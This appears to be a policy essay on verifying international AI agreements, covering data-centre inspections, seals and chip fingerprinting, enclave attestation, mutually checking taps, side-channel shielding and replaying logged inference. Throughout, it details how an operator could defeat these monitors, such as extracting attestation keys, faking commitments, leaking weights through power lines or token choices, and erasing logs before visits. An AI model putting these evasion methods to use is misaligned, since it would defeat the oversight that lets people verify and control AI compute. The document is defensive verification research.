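Inspectors would start by securing the exits. INF inspectors could patrol the perimeter and search any vehicle large enough to carry an item covered by the treaty. Challenge inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving a chemical site, but they have no right to search departing staff or their private cars. Under similar rules, inspectors at a data centre could show that no lorry-load of chips left after they arrived. These checks wouldn't stop someone from carrying out a model's weights on a memory stick or sending them over the network.

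The team would then check that the building matches the plans supplied by the operator, a process known in nuclear safeguards as design information verification. Baker and colleagues suggest that similar checks could rule out hidden rooms containing undeclared clusters. An operator can't move walls, transformers or cooling pipes overnight, so a day's warning should make little difference. However, the check covers only this site, and finding others is a separate problem.

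How small a space inspectors may search also matters. INF inspectors could not look inside rooms or containers too small for a missile or launcher, which made inspections much less intrusive for the host. Because servers are much smaller than missiles, data centre inspectors would have to search far more places, unless the agreement exempted rooms with too little power and cooling for a worthwhile cluster.

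Inspectors would next count the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving each AI chip a unique identifier, which inspectors would match with the declared inventory. They would also confirm that the site uses only approved types of chip and that its total computing power is within any agreed limit. Identifiers make it harder to present the same chips at two sites. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, used such identifiers to track mobile missiles (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Verification of New START*).

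A full count may take too long. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, eight to a server. Suppose also that the INF rules apply, with ten inspectors working in pairs for 24 hours. If a pair needs one minute to find a server and read its labels, checking all 12,500 servers takes almost 42 hours. A random sample is more practical. If 1% of the servers don't match the declaration, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. The five pairs could do that in ten hours, spending ten minutes on each server.

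Inspectors cannot tell from the count whether the labels are genuine or what the chips have been computing. An operator with enough warning might also bring in hardware from elsewhere to cover a shortfall, which is a reason to freeze hardware movements and visit several sites at once. The INF Treaty allowed each side to carry out up to ten of its initial inspections at the same time, but only one short-notice inspection at a time.

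Inspectors would also examine the seals and cameras that earlier teams left. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the equipment since the last visit, if the seal can be trusted. The notice period should matter little for seals, because the operator shouldn't be able to restore one after breaking it. Camera footage is more vulnerable, because the operator could erase anything stored only on its own machines, so the verifier needs its own copy.

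Inspectors can trace cables to learn which chips can exchange data quickly and whether every cable leaving the building passes through a network tap. This would help enforce limits on the links between groups of chips, such as Scher and Thiergart's example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else. Tracing cables reveals which connections are possible, but not what data passed along them. Staff can also replug some cables during the notice period, and they can reconfigure network switches through software much faster.

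The team might take some hardware away for laboratory tests, which could reveal altered chips that look normal on site. Inspectors should choose the pieces themselves, after the freeze begins, so that the operator can't prepare them. Since the tests may destroy the chips, the sample will probably be small. A sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including an altered chip if one chip in ten has been altered, but only 26% if one in a hundred has. The tests can therefore rule out widespread tampering much more easily than tampering with a few chips. The tests also can't show what software ran on the chips last month.

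Interviews can reveal older activity, since an engineer may remember an unexplained job long after the operator has deleted every trace of it. Wasil and colleagues propose semi-structured interviews with key staff at AI developers, and the same method could work at a data centre. The notice period gives managers time to coach staff or send them away, so inspectors should ask for people by name from a list they already hold, and shouldn't treat consistent answers as proof of compliance.

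Finally, inspectors would read the site's records. Wasil and colleagues want them to examine chip activity logs and evidence of large training runs, but add that visits probably can't detect unauthorised training unless the chips keep activity logs in some form. They name hidden hardware and doctored logs as the main ways to deceive inspectors at a data centre, so inspectors need to check the count and the records against each other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes much the same checks for companies under national law. Regulators would check that nobody had tampered with or diverted the chips, and that their own findings matched the operator's usage reports.

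### Managed access

Operators have secrets unrelated to compliance. Managed access lets the host shield these secrets, as long as it answers the inspectors' question another way.

In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site. It may also offer random selective access, which lets the inspectors choose a given number or percentage of buildings to enter. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has protected has no connection with the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host may not use these rights to conceal a violation.

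The INF Treaty also put the burden of proof on the host. In some inspections, if a covered object was large enough to be a missile, the host had to show that it wasn't one, for example by weighing it. Under the treaty, inspectors could bring tape measures, scales and radiation detectors, but the host's escorts took the photographs.

Managed access works well when a simple measurement can answer the inspectors' question. A missile has a minimum size and weight, so a host can prove that a covered object isn't a missile without revealing what it is. Some questions about data centres are similar. The operator could partly uncover a rack to show that it holds storage drives, or use a power meter to show that a group of chips is switched off.

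No such measurement can reliably distinguish a chip that is training a model from one that is running a finished model. The chemical rules would be particularly unhelpful here because they let the host cover computers and log them off, and the computers are what inspectors come to a data centre to check. The rules also leave the host and the team to negotiate the extent of access during the visit. An AI agreement would need to settle beforehand what evidence the operator must give inspectors when it refuses to show them code or weights.

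### What states have done with inspection rights

States have often used inspections that required no accusation. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the INF Treaty allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for its first three years. New START allowed each side 18 a year, and the *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) reports that both countries used all 18 in 2011. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* reports 328 inspections between February 2011 and April 2020. Two countries each making 18 inspections a year would make 324 in nine years, so both sides must have used nearly all of their inspections throughout.

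These numbers are far above the three or seven a year that the two sides argued over in 1963, but the inspections had a different purpose. New START inspectors went to declared bases to confirm data that the other side had supplied, while inspectors under a test ban would have investigated suspicious tremors. Daley notes that the negotiators in 1963 also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise on the number might not have been enough for an agreement.

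Challenge inspections, by contrast, can cover any facility in a member state, declared or undeclared, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. This makes them the closest precedent for a surprise visit to a suspected secret data centre. Yet no country appears ever to have requested one, although the Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. One reason, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, is that states don't invoke the right when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. The accuser also has to describe its concern and supply the appropriate information behind it, which could expose intelligence sources.

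Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore let unusual patterns in compute data trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This seems sensible, but the political argument would then come earlier, when the parties have to agree on what counts as unusual. A regular quota is simpler, and states have shown they will use it.

Even a quota depends on the host's continued consent. New START inspections stopped in April 2020 because of the pandemic. The Federation of American Scientists judged at the time that notifications and national technical means (a country's own satellites and other sensors) were adequate without them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that it refused inspections and stopped providing data. The treaty expired in February 2026. A similar interruption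 would leave a verifier of data centres worse off, because satellites cannot observe computations the way they observe missile bases.

### The Uppsala findings on remote monitoring

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also used Uppsala University's database of arms-control agreements to analyse 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used international inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate.

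International inspectorates used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other. The IAEA's cameras and seals, for example, keep working at declared facilities after its inspectors leave. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with on-site inspections as a backstop.

The data support this only in part. They show which methods treaties provided for, but a common method is not necessarily effective. The agencies that use remote monitoring most also have the most to gain from it. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, and cameras save it a lot of travel. The data also cover only 99 mechanisms, divided among different kinds of inspector, so a few unusual treaties could change the ratio considerably. The finding is good evidence that countries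 will accept permanent equipment from an international body. It is rather discouraging for an agreement in which the United States and China inspect each other, because pairs of states have seldom used remote monitoring.

The study identifies three ways the comparison between arms control and AI fails. One is that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI inspectors might therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while a chemical inspector can often just test whether a substance is present. This problem is smaller for rules on the number of chips or the size of training runs, which is one attraction of them.

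Pay is another difficulty. Inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Counting servers and checking seals doesn't require one of those engineers, but assessing a model or a set of training records might. The third difficulty is how fast AI changes. Chemical inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so AI inspection procedures would need continual revision.

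### What an operator can change between visits

Arms inspectors can rely on counting warheads because a warhead still exists after they leave, and moving it takes time and equipment. A data centre operator, however, can change software in seconds. Visits to a data centre therefore seem useful mainly for confirming the number of chips and checking that the monitoring equipment has not been tampered with. That equipment would probably have to verify everything else, including what software the chips run.

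Suppose an operator secretly removes many of a site's chips for 30 days, and inspectors visit on 18 randomly chosen days a year. The chance that at least one visit falls within the 30 days is 79%. If the 18 visits have to cover 18 sites, with one visit each, the chance falls to 8%. More visits don't help detect a forbidden job if the operator can always stop it and delete the evidence after the notice arrives and before the inspectors enter.

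But weapons inspections under New START also relied on records to cover the time between visits. The two sides exchanged 21,727 notifications of launcher movements and activities in about ten years, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left its factory at Votkinsk. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes on-site inspections as a way to confirm the information that the two sides share. Inspectors at a data centre could likewise audit records of computation. Each side could check some of the missile records independently by satellite, whereas records of computation have to come from equipment that the operator can't alter. If the verifier already holds commitments to last month's logs, it can detect that an operator deleted the logs before a visit, because the operator can no longer produce data that match the commitments.

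The argument also leaves out some evidence that can't be erased in seconds, such as staff members' memories and suppliers' invoices. A power meter controlled by the verifier would record any sudden drop in consumption just after the notice, although switching to permitted work might not cause one. These clues can justify a closer look but are unlikely to prove a violation by themselves.

Resident inspectors would remove the notice period. Scher and colleagues include in-person inspectors at data centres in their draft treaty, and observe that American meat producers can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. The INF Treaty is also a precedent. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk missile factory and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

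Inspectors who lived at a data centre could see someone remove chips or open a sealed cabinet as it happened, but they couldn't see what the chips were computing. US inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory never needed to go inside, because a missile had to leave through a gate and the treaty allowed only one road and one railway line for anything that size. Inspectors watching the exits of a data centre could miss its most valuable product, which can leave along a cable.

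The argument therefore holds for most of what a visit can establish, with interviews as the main exception. Cutting the notice from 24 hours to two would make the chip count more reliable and hurried changes to the wiring riskier, but it would do little about software. A government that can't negotiate both very short notice and permanent monitoring equipment should probably give up the short notice first.

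### What trial inspections could settle

Several of these judgments are guesses that a trial could replace with measurements. Belfield lists trial audits and inspections of data centres among the steps towards an international AI agency. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team devises ways to evade verification and another tries to detect the evasion, although they mean discussions rather than visits to real sites.

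In a realistic trial, the operator's team would secretly make changes, such as removing some servers, breaking a seal or running a forbidden training job. The organisers would vary the notice between none, two hours and 24 hours, and include sites with no violations to measure how often inspectors accuse an honest operator. A separate team could then test managed access directly by working out which commercial or military secrets the inspectors' notes reveal.

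One successful visit would be weak evidence that inspections work. Even if inspectors found all of 20 hidden changes, their true failure rate could still be as high as one in seven, at the 95% confidence level. The trials would also need to measure how long it takes to check a server, since this determines how many inspectors a site with 100,000 chips needs.

The most informative result would be whether inspectors who arrived without notice could regularly find evidence of the forbidden training job from the building, the machines and the staff, without help from permanent monitoring equipment. If they could, visits would be considerably more useful than the argument about software suggests. If they found evidence only when that equipment had already been recording, shorter notice would be a poor substitute for it.

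## Whether monitoring equipment can be trusted inside the inspected building

Inspectors leave after a day or two, so evidence about what the chips do the rest of the time has to come from equipment that stays in the building. The verifier worries that the prover, which controls the building, will make this equipment report false readings, while the prover worries that a rival's device inside its most sensitive facility will be used to spy on it.

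Naci Cankaya of MIRI assumes the worst case on both sides in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. The prover is a government that conspires with all its domestic companies to break the rules. The verifier is another such alliance that wants to steal the prover's weights, code and training data. The equipment has to protect both sides, because either would refuse equipment that protected only the other.

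A cheating prover can't just disable a device, because the verifier would notice that commitments had stopped arriving. It has to make the device produce false commitments that still appear valid when the verifier later asks for the data behind them. However, Cankaya concedes that the prover can build replicas of the equipment and practise on them in secret. It doesn't need to touch the real equipment until it has a reliable method.

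### Seals, fingerprints and guards

Ansari thinks monitoring hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, like the IAEA's equipment, rather than tamper-proof. This seems right for a building the other side owns. A state with enough time and tools can probably open any device, so the verifier most needs to be able to tell when it has done so.

Seals are the simplest layer. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) suggests setting the verifier's electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles. The verifier records the particles' positions, so anyone who cut into the resin would have to put them all back to avoid detection. The seal can't reveal whether a device was altered in the factory. A hard enclosure around the electronics adds some resistance to tampering, but Ansari notes that putting every check on one processor inside such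 an enclosure creates a single point of failure.

Cameras and door records show who came near the equipment. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes linking tamper-evident cameras and access controls to signed statements from the chips, so that an outsider could check the state of the whole data centre. Much of the technology exists piecemeal, but Aarne points out that governments can't mandate it or make agreements about it without precise standards.

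Equipment can also be swapped for a copy. Physically unclonable functions, which measure the tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip unique, might help detect this. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tested the idea on 24 Nvidia H200 chips. Its program makes the parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. The verifier would record each chip's results before sale and later have it repeat the race with settings the owner can't predict.

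A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. With so few chips, the 95% confidence interval for paired runs still allows an error rate of 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 mistakes at a site with 100,000 chips. Tee and Happel haven't yet shown that fingerprints stay the same as chips age or change temperature, or that an attacker couldn't compute the right answer without the chip. Even a perfect fingerprint would not detect hardware hidden next to the chip.

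Cankaya doubts that any of these layers will stop a highly capable state in the near future, "if ever", so he wants people or sensors to watch the equipment continuously. The human guards would come from diverse backgrounds, so that one government could not easily corrupt them all.

The remaining layer is to take away randomly chosen devices and dismantle them. Laboratories already use X-rays to compare electronic parts with a known good example, and they can examine a part more thoroughly by destroying it. MIRI assumes that a rack costs $4 million, so destroying ten would cost $40 million. If 1% of racks had been altered, there would be only a 10% chance that those ten included one. A 95% chance would require destroying about 300 racks, at a cost of $1.2 billion. Inspectors would do better to concentrate on cheap parts, which MIRI says include some of the most important hiding places. MIRI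 is unsure whether dismantling favours the inspector or the evader overall.

### What a chip's signature is worth

Attestation might let a verifier avoid much of this physical work. Confidential computing keeps programs and data in a protected area of the chip, called an enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an outsider can check what is running inside it:

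1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check signatures made with that key.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory.
3. Each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control, so the hashes cover everything from the start-up code to the final program.
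4. The outsider sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing this number and the hashes, which stops anyone from passing off an old report as new.
5. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. It sends its data only if they all match.

The last step works best if the software is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, because anyone can then rebuild it and find out what the hash should be. Otherwise the outsider knows only that the software hasn't changed.

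Nvidia has offered these features since its Hopper chips, which include the H100. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) reports that the chip proves its identity with a built-in key, runs only firmware (its lowest-level software) that Nvidia has signed, and needs a compatible Intel or AMD processor beside it. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a whole rack, and Nvidia reports inference at up to 98% of normal speed. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, do not yet support this kind of protection, according to the newsletter writer elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

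A valid signature proves only that whoever signed the report had the key. If the prover extracts the key from a chip, it can sign a false report that looks exactly like a genuine one. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech used physical access to a server to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems, and that such keys can also undermine Nvidia's protection. Intel (2025) replied that this type of physical attack remains outside the scope of its protection.

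Academic work often makes the same exclusion. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting to the properties of large AI models, treats physical attacks as out of scope and assumes that the Intel and Nvidia hardware is trustworthy. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers have accepted weaker protection against physical attack in return for speed, so customers must also trust the cloud company to guard the machines. That trust is reasonable for a bank that rents servers, but not under a treaty, where the party guarding the machines is the one under suspicion.

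The supply chain raises a similar problem. Trask and colleagues say that the guarantees hold unless the operator and the manufacturer collude. An American verifier would have to assume that a Chinese operator and a Chinese chip maker might collude, and a Chinese verifier would have to assume the same of an American operator and Nvidia. Neither could rule this out by reading the code. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how Nvidia's system works from fragmentary documents and experiments, because only one component is open-source.

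The technology is still useful where the parties have some trust in each other. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) says that it already works on a limited scale for low-sensitivity data.

### Two trials with friendly parties

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave with the AI developer Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to find out whether two organisations could agree on a test and run it without revealing their confidential material to each other. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, used harmless stand-ins: GPT-2, an old public model, for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a biology dataset for the institute's secret questions.

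OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a trial in which both sides approved the code and sent their files to an enclave on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. Only the researcher who had started the test received the result. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Agreeing on what to run took longest, while the transfers and computation took only 71 seconds. The trial provides little evidence about security, because it involved nothing worth stealing and was not designed to test the enclave against attack. The paper acknowledges that the trial missed its central milestone, which was to protect the real secrets of two organisations.

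A second trial, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August, did involve real secrets. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's commercial models, with unpublished questions. Trask and colleagues admit several gaps. Some of Google's code was too difficult to replace with open-source code, so outsiders couldn't inspect all of it. They also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

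AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. That may be sensible for a cooperative audit, and it protects the questions better than typing them into the company's public service. But Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave, so a verifier who suspected Google of cheating would have learned very little from the signature.

### Why rivals may never share a trusted chip

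If neither side trusts the other's chips, they could try to design one together, but it would be hard to show that the finished chip matches the design. Cankaya cites research in which a hidden change altered only the chemical treatment of a chip's silicon. It added no components and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. Cankaya and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single checking technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Software updates can't repair a tampered chip after installation.

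Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for about thirty years. To confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, they need to measure its radiation, but the full measurement could reveal how the warhead works. Engineers therefore built information barriers, which analyse the measurement internally and show only a pass or a fail. The host fears the device will leak the measurement, and the inspector fears the host has rigged the result.

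Two American designs were kept simple so that both sides could trust them. CIVET ran jointly developed software on basic hardware that both sides could inspect fully. TRIS used custom hardware to perform a single operation on a simplified radiation spectrum. Cankaya interprets this history as showing that researchers failed to build a jointly trusted system more complex than an extremely simple chip. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics.

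A network tap is harder to trust than an information barrier because it needs a sophisticated processor just to turn rapid pulses of light into bits, before it can copy anything. The nuclear record is therefore strong evidence against basing a treaty on a shared AI chip or a shared general-purpose processor. It is weaker evidence against the simple devices that Harack and colleagues hope rivals could make together using older manufacturing methods, because the nuclear researchers made some progress with very simple chips.

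### Devices that check each other

Cankaya proposes doing without the shared chip. Each side trusts only its own processors, and the parts that both must trust do no computing. The main one is the optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. Either side can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory. Another is the one-way link, which can have a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other, so nothing can travel back.

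These parts let each side watch the other's devices. Suppose the verifier's tap has to send commitments out of the prover's building:

1. The tap computes commitments to the traffic on a cable. The prover keeps its own copy of the traffic.
2. A splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover computes the same commitments and compares them, so the tap can't slip stolen data into its messages unnoticed.
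3. The tap might still hide a message in the timing or colour of the light. The prover's gateway therefore turns the light into an electrical signal and back into new light, and sends it on at times the tap can't control.
4. The verifier now has to worry that the gateway changed the commitments. A second splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to the verifier's device, which checks that nothing is different.

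A secret can leave, or a false commitment arrive, only if one side's device gets past a check run by the other. Whoever chooses the random numbers could also hide a message in them, so Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol. In the usual version, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and they combine the two. The result is random if at least one side chose its number at random.

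At some point, verification requires analysing the prover's actual data. Cankaya proposes doing this in a small isolated room inside the prover's data centre, using at least three machines, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the machines receive the same data, and a result leaves the room only if their answers match. If one machine adds a stolen secret to its answer, the answers no longer match and no result is released.

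But the verifier's machine can use the mismatch to leak one bit to its owner, by causing a fault on purpose so that the owner sees no result arrive. The parties would need to limit unexplained faults, though not to zero, because machines also fail by accident. At one fault a week, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take almost five years, although the timing of the faults could carry further information.

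The cross-checks also depend on the machines not sharing a weakness. If all three contained the same flawed component, one attack might fool them all, so each party would need separate suppliers and separately written software. Cankaya lists other open problems, including how to install the devices securely, power them and raise an alarm that neither side can block. The design is a working draft, and Cankaya invites readers to find mistakes in it.

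Even so, this approach seems more promising than a shared chip, because its most important parts are simple enough to inspect. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The building would still need guards and walls, because a splitter can't detect data that bypasses the cable.

### Leaks that bypass the cables

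Data can leave a room without using a monitored cable, for example as radio waves or sound, through power lines, cooling water or a hidden optical fibre, or in someone's pocket. MIRI argues that trying to stop every such leak would be far too expensive for a large data centre, and that the verifier should instead limit these side channels to a few kilobits per second (a kilobit is 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes).

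The reasoning rests on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the greatest rate at which any signal can carry information:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. Limiting a radio band one gigahertz wide to one kilobit per second requires noise about 1.4 million times as powerful as the signal.

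The verifier can lower a covert transmission's signal-to-noise ratio by using metal enclosures and filters to weaken the signal and jammers to add noise. Sensors also force an evader to keep the signal faint. They can still work alongside the jammers, because the verifier knows what noise it is producing and can subtract it from the readings. Inspectors look for hidden transmitters, which have no legitimate place in a server.

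MIRI prices the parts at $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks. The racks cost about $32 million, so the parts add between 0.1% and 0.5% to the cost. The estimate excludes guards and any hardware that inspectors destroy, which could easily cost more than the shielding.

Power cables look like the weak point, because filters have to let slow signals through along with the electricity. By MIRI's figures, the 64 cables that feed eight racks could together carry between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits per second after filtering. MIRI relies on added noise to reduce each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second. Engineers have shown that ordinary radios can subtract their own noise, but Cankaya lists a hardware demonstration against side channels as future work.

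If the limit holds, it protects large files very well. One terabyte of weights is 8 × 10^12 bits, which would take 8 × 10^9 seconds, or about 250 years, to leave the building at 1,000 bits per second. The limit gives much less protection to short secrets, as the table shows.

| What leaks | Size | Time at 1 kilobit per second | Time at 1 bit per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | A quarter of a second | 4 minutes |
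| One-page description of an algorithm | 3,000 bytes | 24 seconds | 7 hours |
| Code for a new training method | 1 megabyte | 2 hours | 3 months |
| Weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, one byte each | 70 gigabytes | 18 years | 18,000 years |
| Weights of a larger model | 1 terabyte | 250 years | 250,000 years |

Even shielding a thousand times better would let the page out within a working day. Much of what a secret computation might produce could also leak out. If a forbidden experiment compares two training methods, its main result may be a single bit. A hidden model's written answers could get out too, since one kilobit per second carries 125 characters of plain text every second. The shielding makes it very hard to remove a secretly trained model, but the verifier needs other evidence to rule out secret research or secret use of a model on the site.

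The 250-year estimate is also for a single leak. MIRI's example enclosure contains eight racks with 576 chips in total, so a site with 100,000 chips would have about 174 enclosures. If each leaked a different part of the same file, the full terabyte would leak in about 18 months at one kilobit per second per enclosure, or three and a half months at five. This would be much riskier for the prover than using one leak, because it would have to escape detection at every enclosure and also get past the defences around the building. Still, an agreement should set the limit for the whole site as well as for each enclosure.

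The standard for leaks to the verifier needs to be much stricter. The machines in the analysis room, some of which belong to the verifier, handle weights, customer data and training data. Cankaya warns that a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter there. The room may need only about three racks, so the prover can guard it far more heavily than the rest of the data centre.

### Attacking a prototype

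MIRI based its estimate on a three-week survey of published work. It claims to have covered every important kind of side channel, but acknowledges that this is a strong claim and asks readers to look for gaps. It also expects governments to want a working prototype, tested against attempts to defeat it, before they rely on the design.

In an open test, the organisers could let attackers alter a group of servers, then put a known file on those shielded racks and give the attackers several months to extract it. They would measure how much of the file got out, whether the sensors or inspectors noticed, and how often the sensors raised false alarms. If attackers could extract a megabit per second undetected, they would have the terabyte in three months, and the cheap version of the shielding would have failed. If skilled teams never got beyond a few kilobits per second, the main claim about weights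 would look fairly secure, at least against methods known outside intelligence agencies.

The cross-checks need a separate test, in which a second team acts as a verifier trying to spy and attempts to learn a single short key. The test would also show how often honest machines disagree, and so how many faults the parties would have to tolerate.

Publishing all the tests might weaken one part of the defence. MIRI wants to keep the sensors' exact sensitivity secret, so that an evader never knows how faint a signal must be to escape detection. The organisers could publish the tests of the shielding and the cross-checks and keep the sensor tests confidential, but the prover would then have to accept sensors in its own building without knowing everything they can pick up.

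## Whether recorded data and repeated calculations can show what the chips did

Even if the taps, seals and guards all work and the verifier receives a genuine commitment to everything that crosses the monitored cables, it has only a long list of codes that reveal nothing about the data behind them. To learn what the chips did, the verifier must make the prover produce some of that data and check that the declared calculation turns the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs.

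### Following one request

Imagine that a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. In the scheme that Cankaya and colleagues outline, and that *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* develops further, this would happen:

1. The request arrives encrypted. A machine at the edge of the site decrypts it and sends it past the tap to the servers that run the model.
2. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The tokens travel back past the same tap in small packets.
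3. The tap computes one commitment for each group of packets, without knowing where one answer ends and the next begins. A group of 150 packets might hold a complete answer of 120 tokens and the first 30 tokens of somebody else's.
4. The commitments go to the verifier, with a copy to the prover. Each side notes when they arrive.
5. The prover keeps the plain data and an index of which requests and answers belong to each commitment.
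6. Weeks later the verifier picks some commitments at random, including the one that covers the contract summary. The prover sends the data behind them to the sealed room in its own building, together with the settings needed to repeat the calculation.
7. Machines in the room recompute the commitment. If it matches, they run the model again on the user's request and compare the new answer with the recorded one. They also apply the agreed rules, for example by checking that the model is on a list of approved ones.
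8. If the machines agree with each other, a short result leaves the room. When nothing is wrong, it need only list the commitments they checked.

A challenge can go wrong in three ways, which differ in how much they prove. If the data are missing or don't match the commitment, the prover has failed outright, because it was responsible for keeping them. If the data match but the replay gives a different answer, the prover may have run something else or recorded a setting wrongly, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the machines in the room produce different results, no result leaves the room and the parties have to investigate.

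The verifier can recheck old records with better software, so a prover who cheats today must also evade checks developed later.

Storing all this data seems affordable. Cankaya and colleagues considered a deliberately pessimistic case, a site with 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with every token sent in its own 200-byte packet. The prover would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Hard drives for that would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site. If the tap made a separate commitment for every packet, the verifier would have to store another 200 petabytes.

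Larger groups of packets reduce the number of commitments and also protect users. A commitment to a single token hides almost nothing, because a model has a vocabulary of only about 200,000 tokens and the verifier could compute the commitment for each one in advance. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each package, or covering about 100 packets with each commitment. However, very large groups require the replay machines to repeat more work for every challenge.

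Nobody has yet built the device. Cankaya and colleagues measured speed only in a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have already built some of the components to run at that speed, which makes the gap less worrying, but nobody has shown that they work together in this design.

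The other traffic passing the tap may be a bigger problem. Administrators log in, servers load files, and scheduling software sends messages all day. The verifier can't regenerate most of this by running a model again, and the *System overview* leaves open how much of a site's outgoing traffic the prover could explain. The site in the storage example sends out 40 gigabytes a second. Even if only 1% of that were unexplained, it could carry a one-terabyte file of weights in 42 minutes.

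### Why a repeated calculation may not match

Replay works only if the same model gives the same answer to the same request. On AI chips it often doesn't, even when everyone is honest. Chips round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, if a chip that keeps three significant digits starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it gets 100, because each sum rounds back down to 100. If it adds the two 0.4s together first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

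An AI chip splits long sums among many small processors, and the order of addition can slightly change the result. That order depends on the type of chip, the software and how the operator has divided the model among chips. It also depends on how many other requests the chip is handling, because servers process requests in batches. A model chooses each token by comparing scores, so a tiny difference can decide a near-tie. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so two answers to the same prompt may then diverge completely. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, identifies another source of variation in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts.

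One response is to tolerate small mismatches. The prover records the random numbers that the model used to choose its tokens, and the replay machine accepts any token that rounding could explain. This catches gross misreporting, but a dishonest prover could still hide data in the wording of answers by choosing among the acceptable tokens. Drawing on earlier experiments, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could be hidden this way. A site with 200,000 chips at full capacity could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a terabyte of weights in under three days. This is more than a hundred times what would escape if every shielded enclosure in a site of that size leaked at one kilobit a second. The estimate assumes the worst case, in which the prover controls every answer, but it suggests that exact replay matters more than better shielding.

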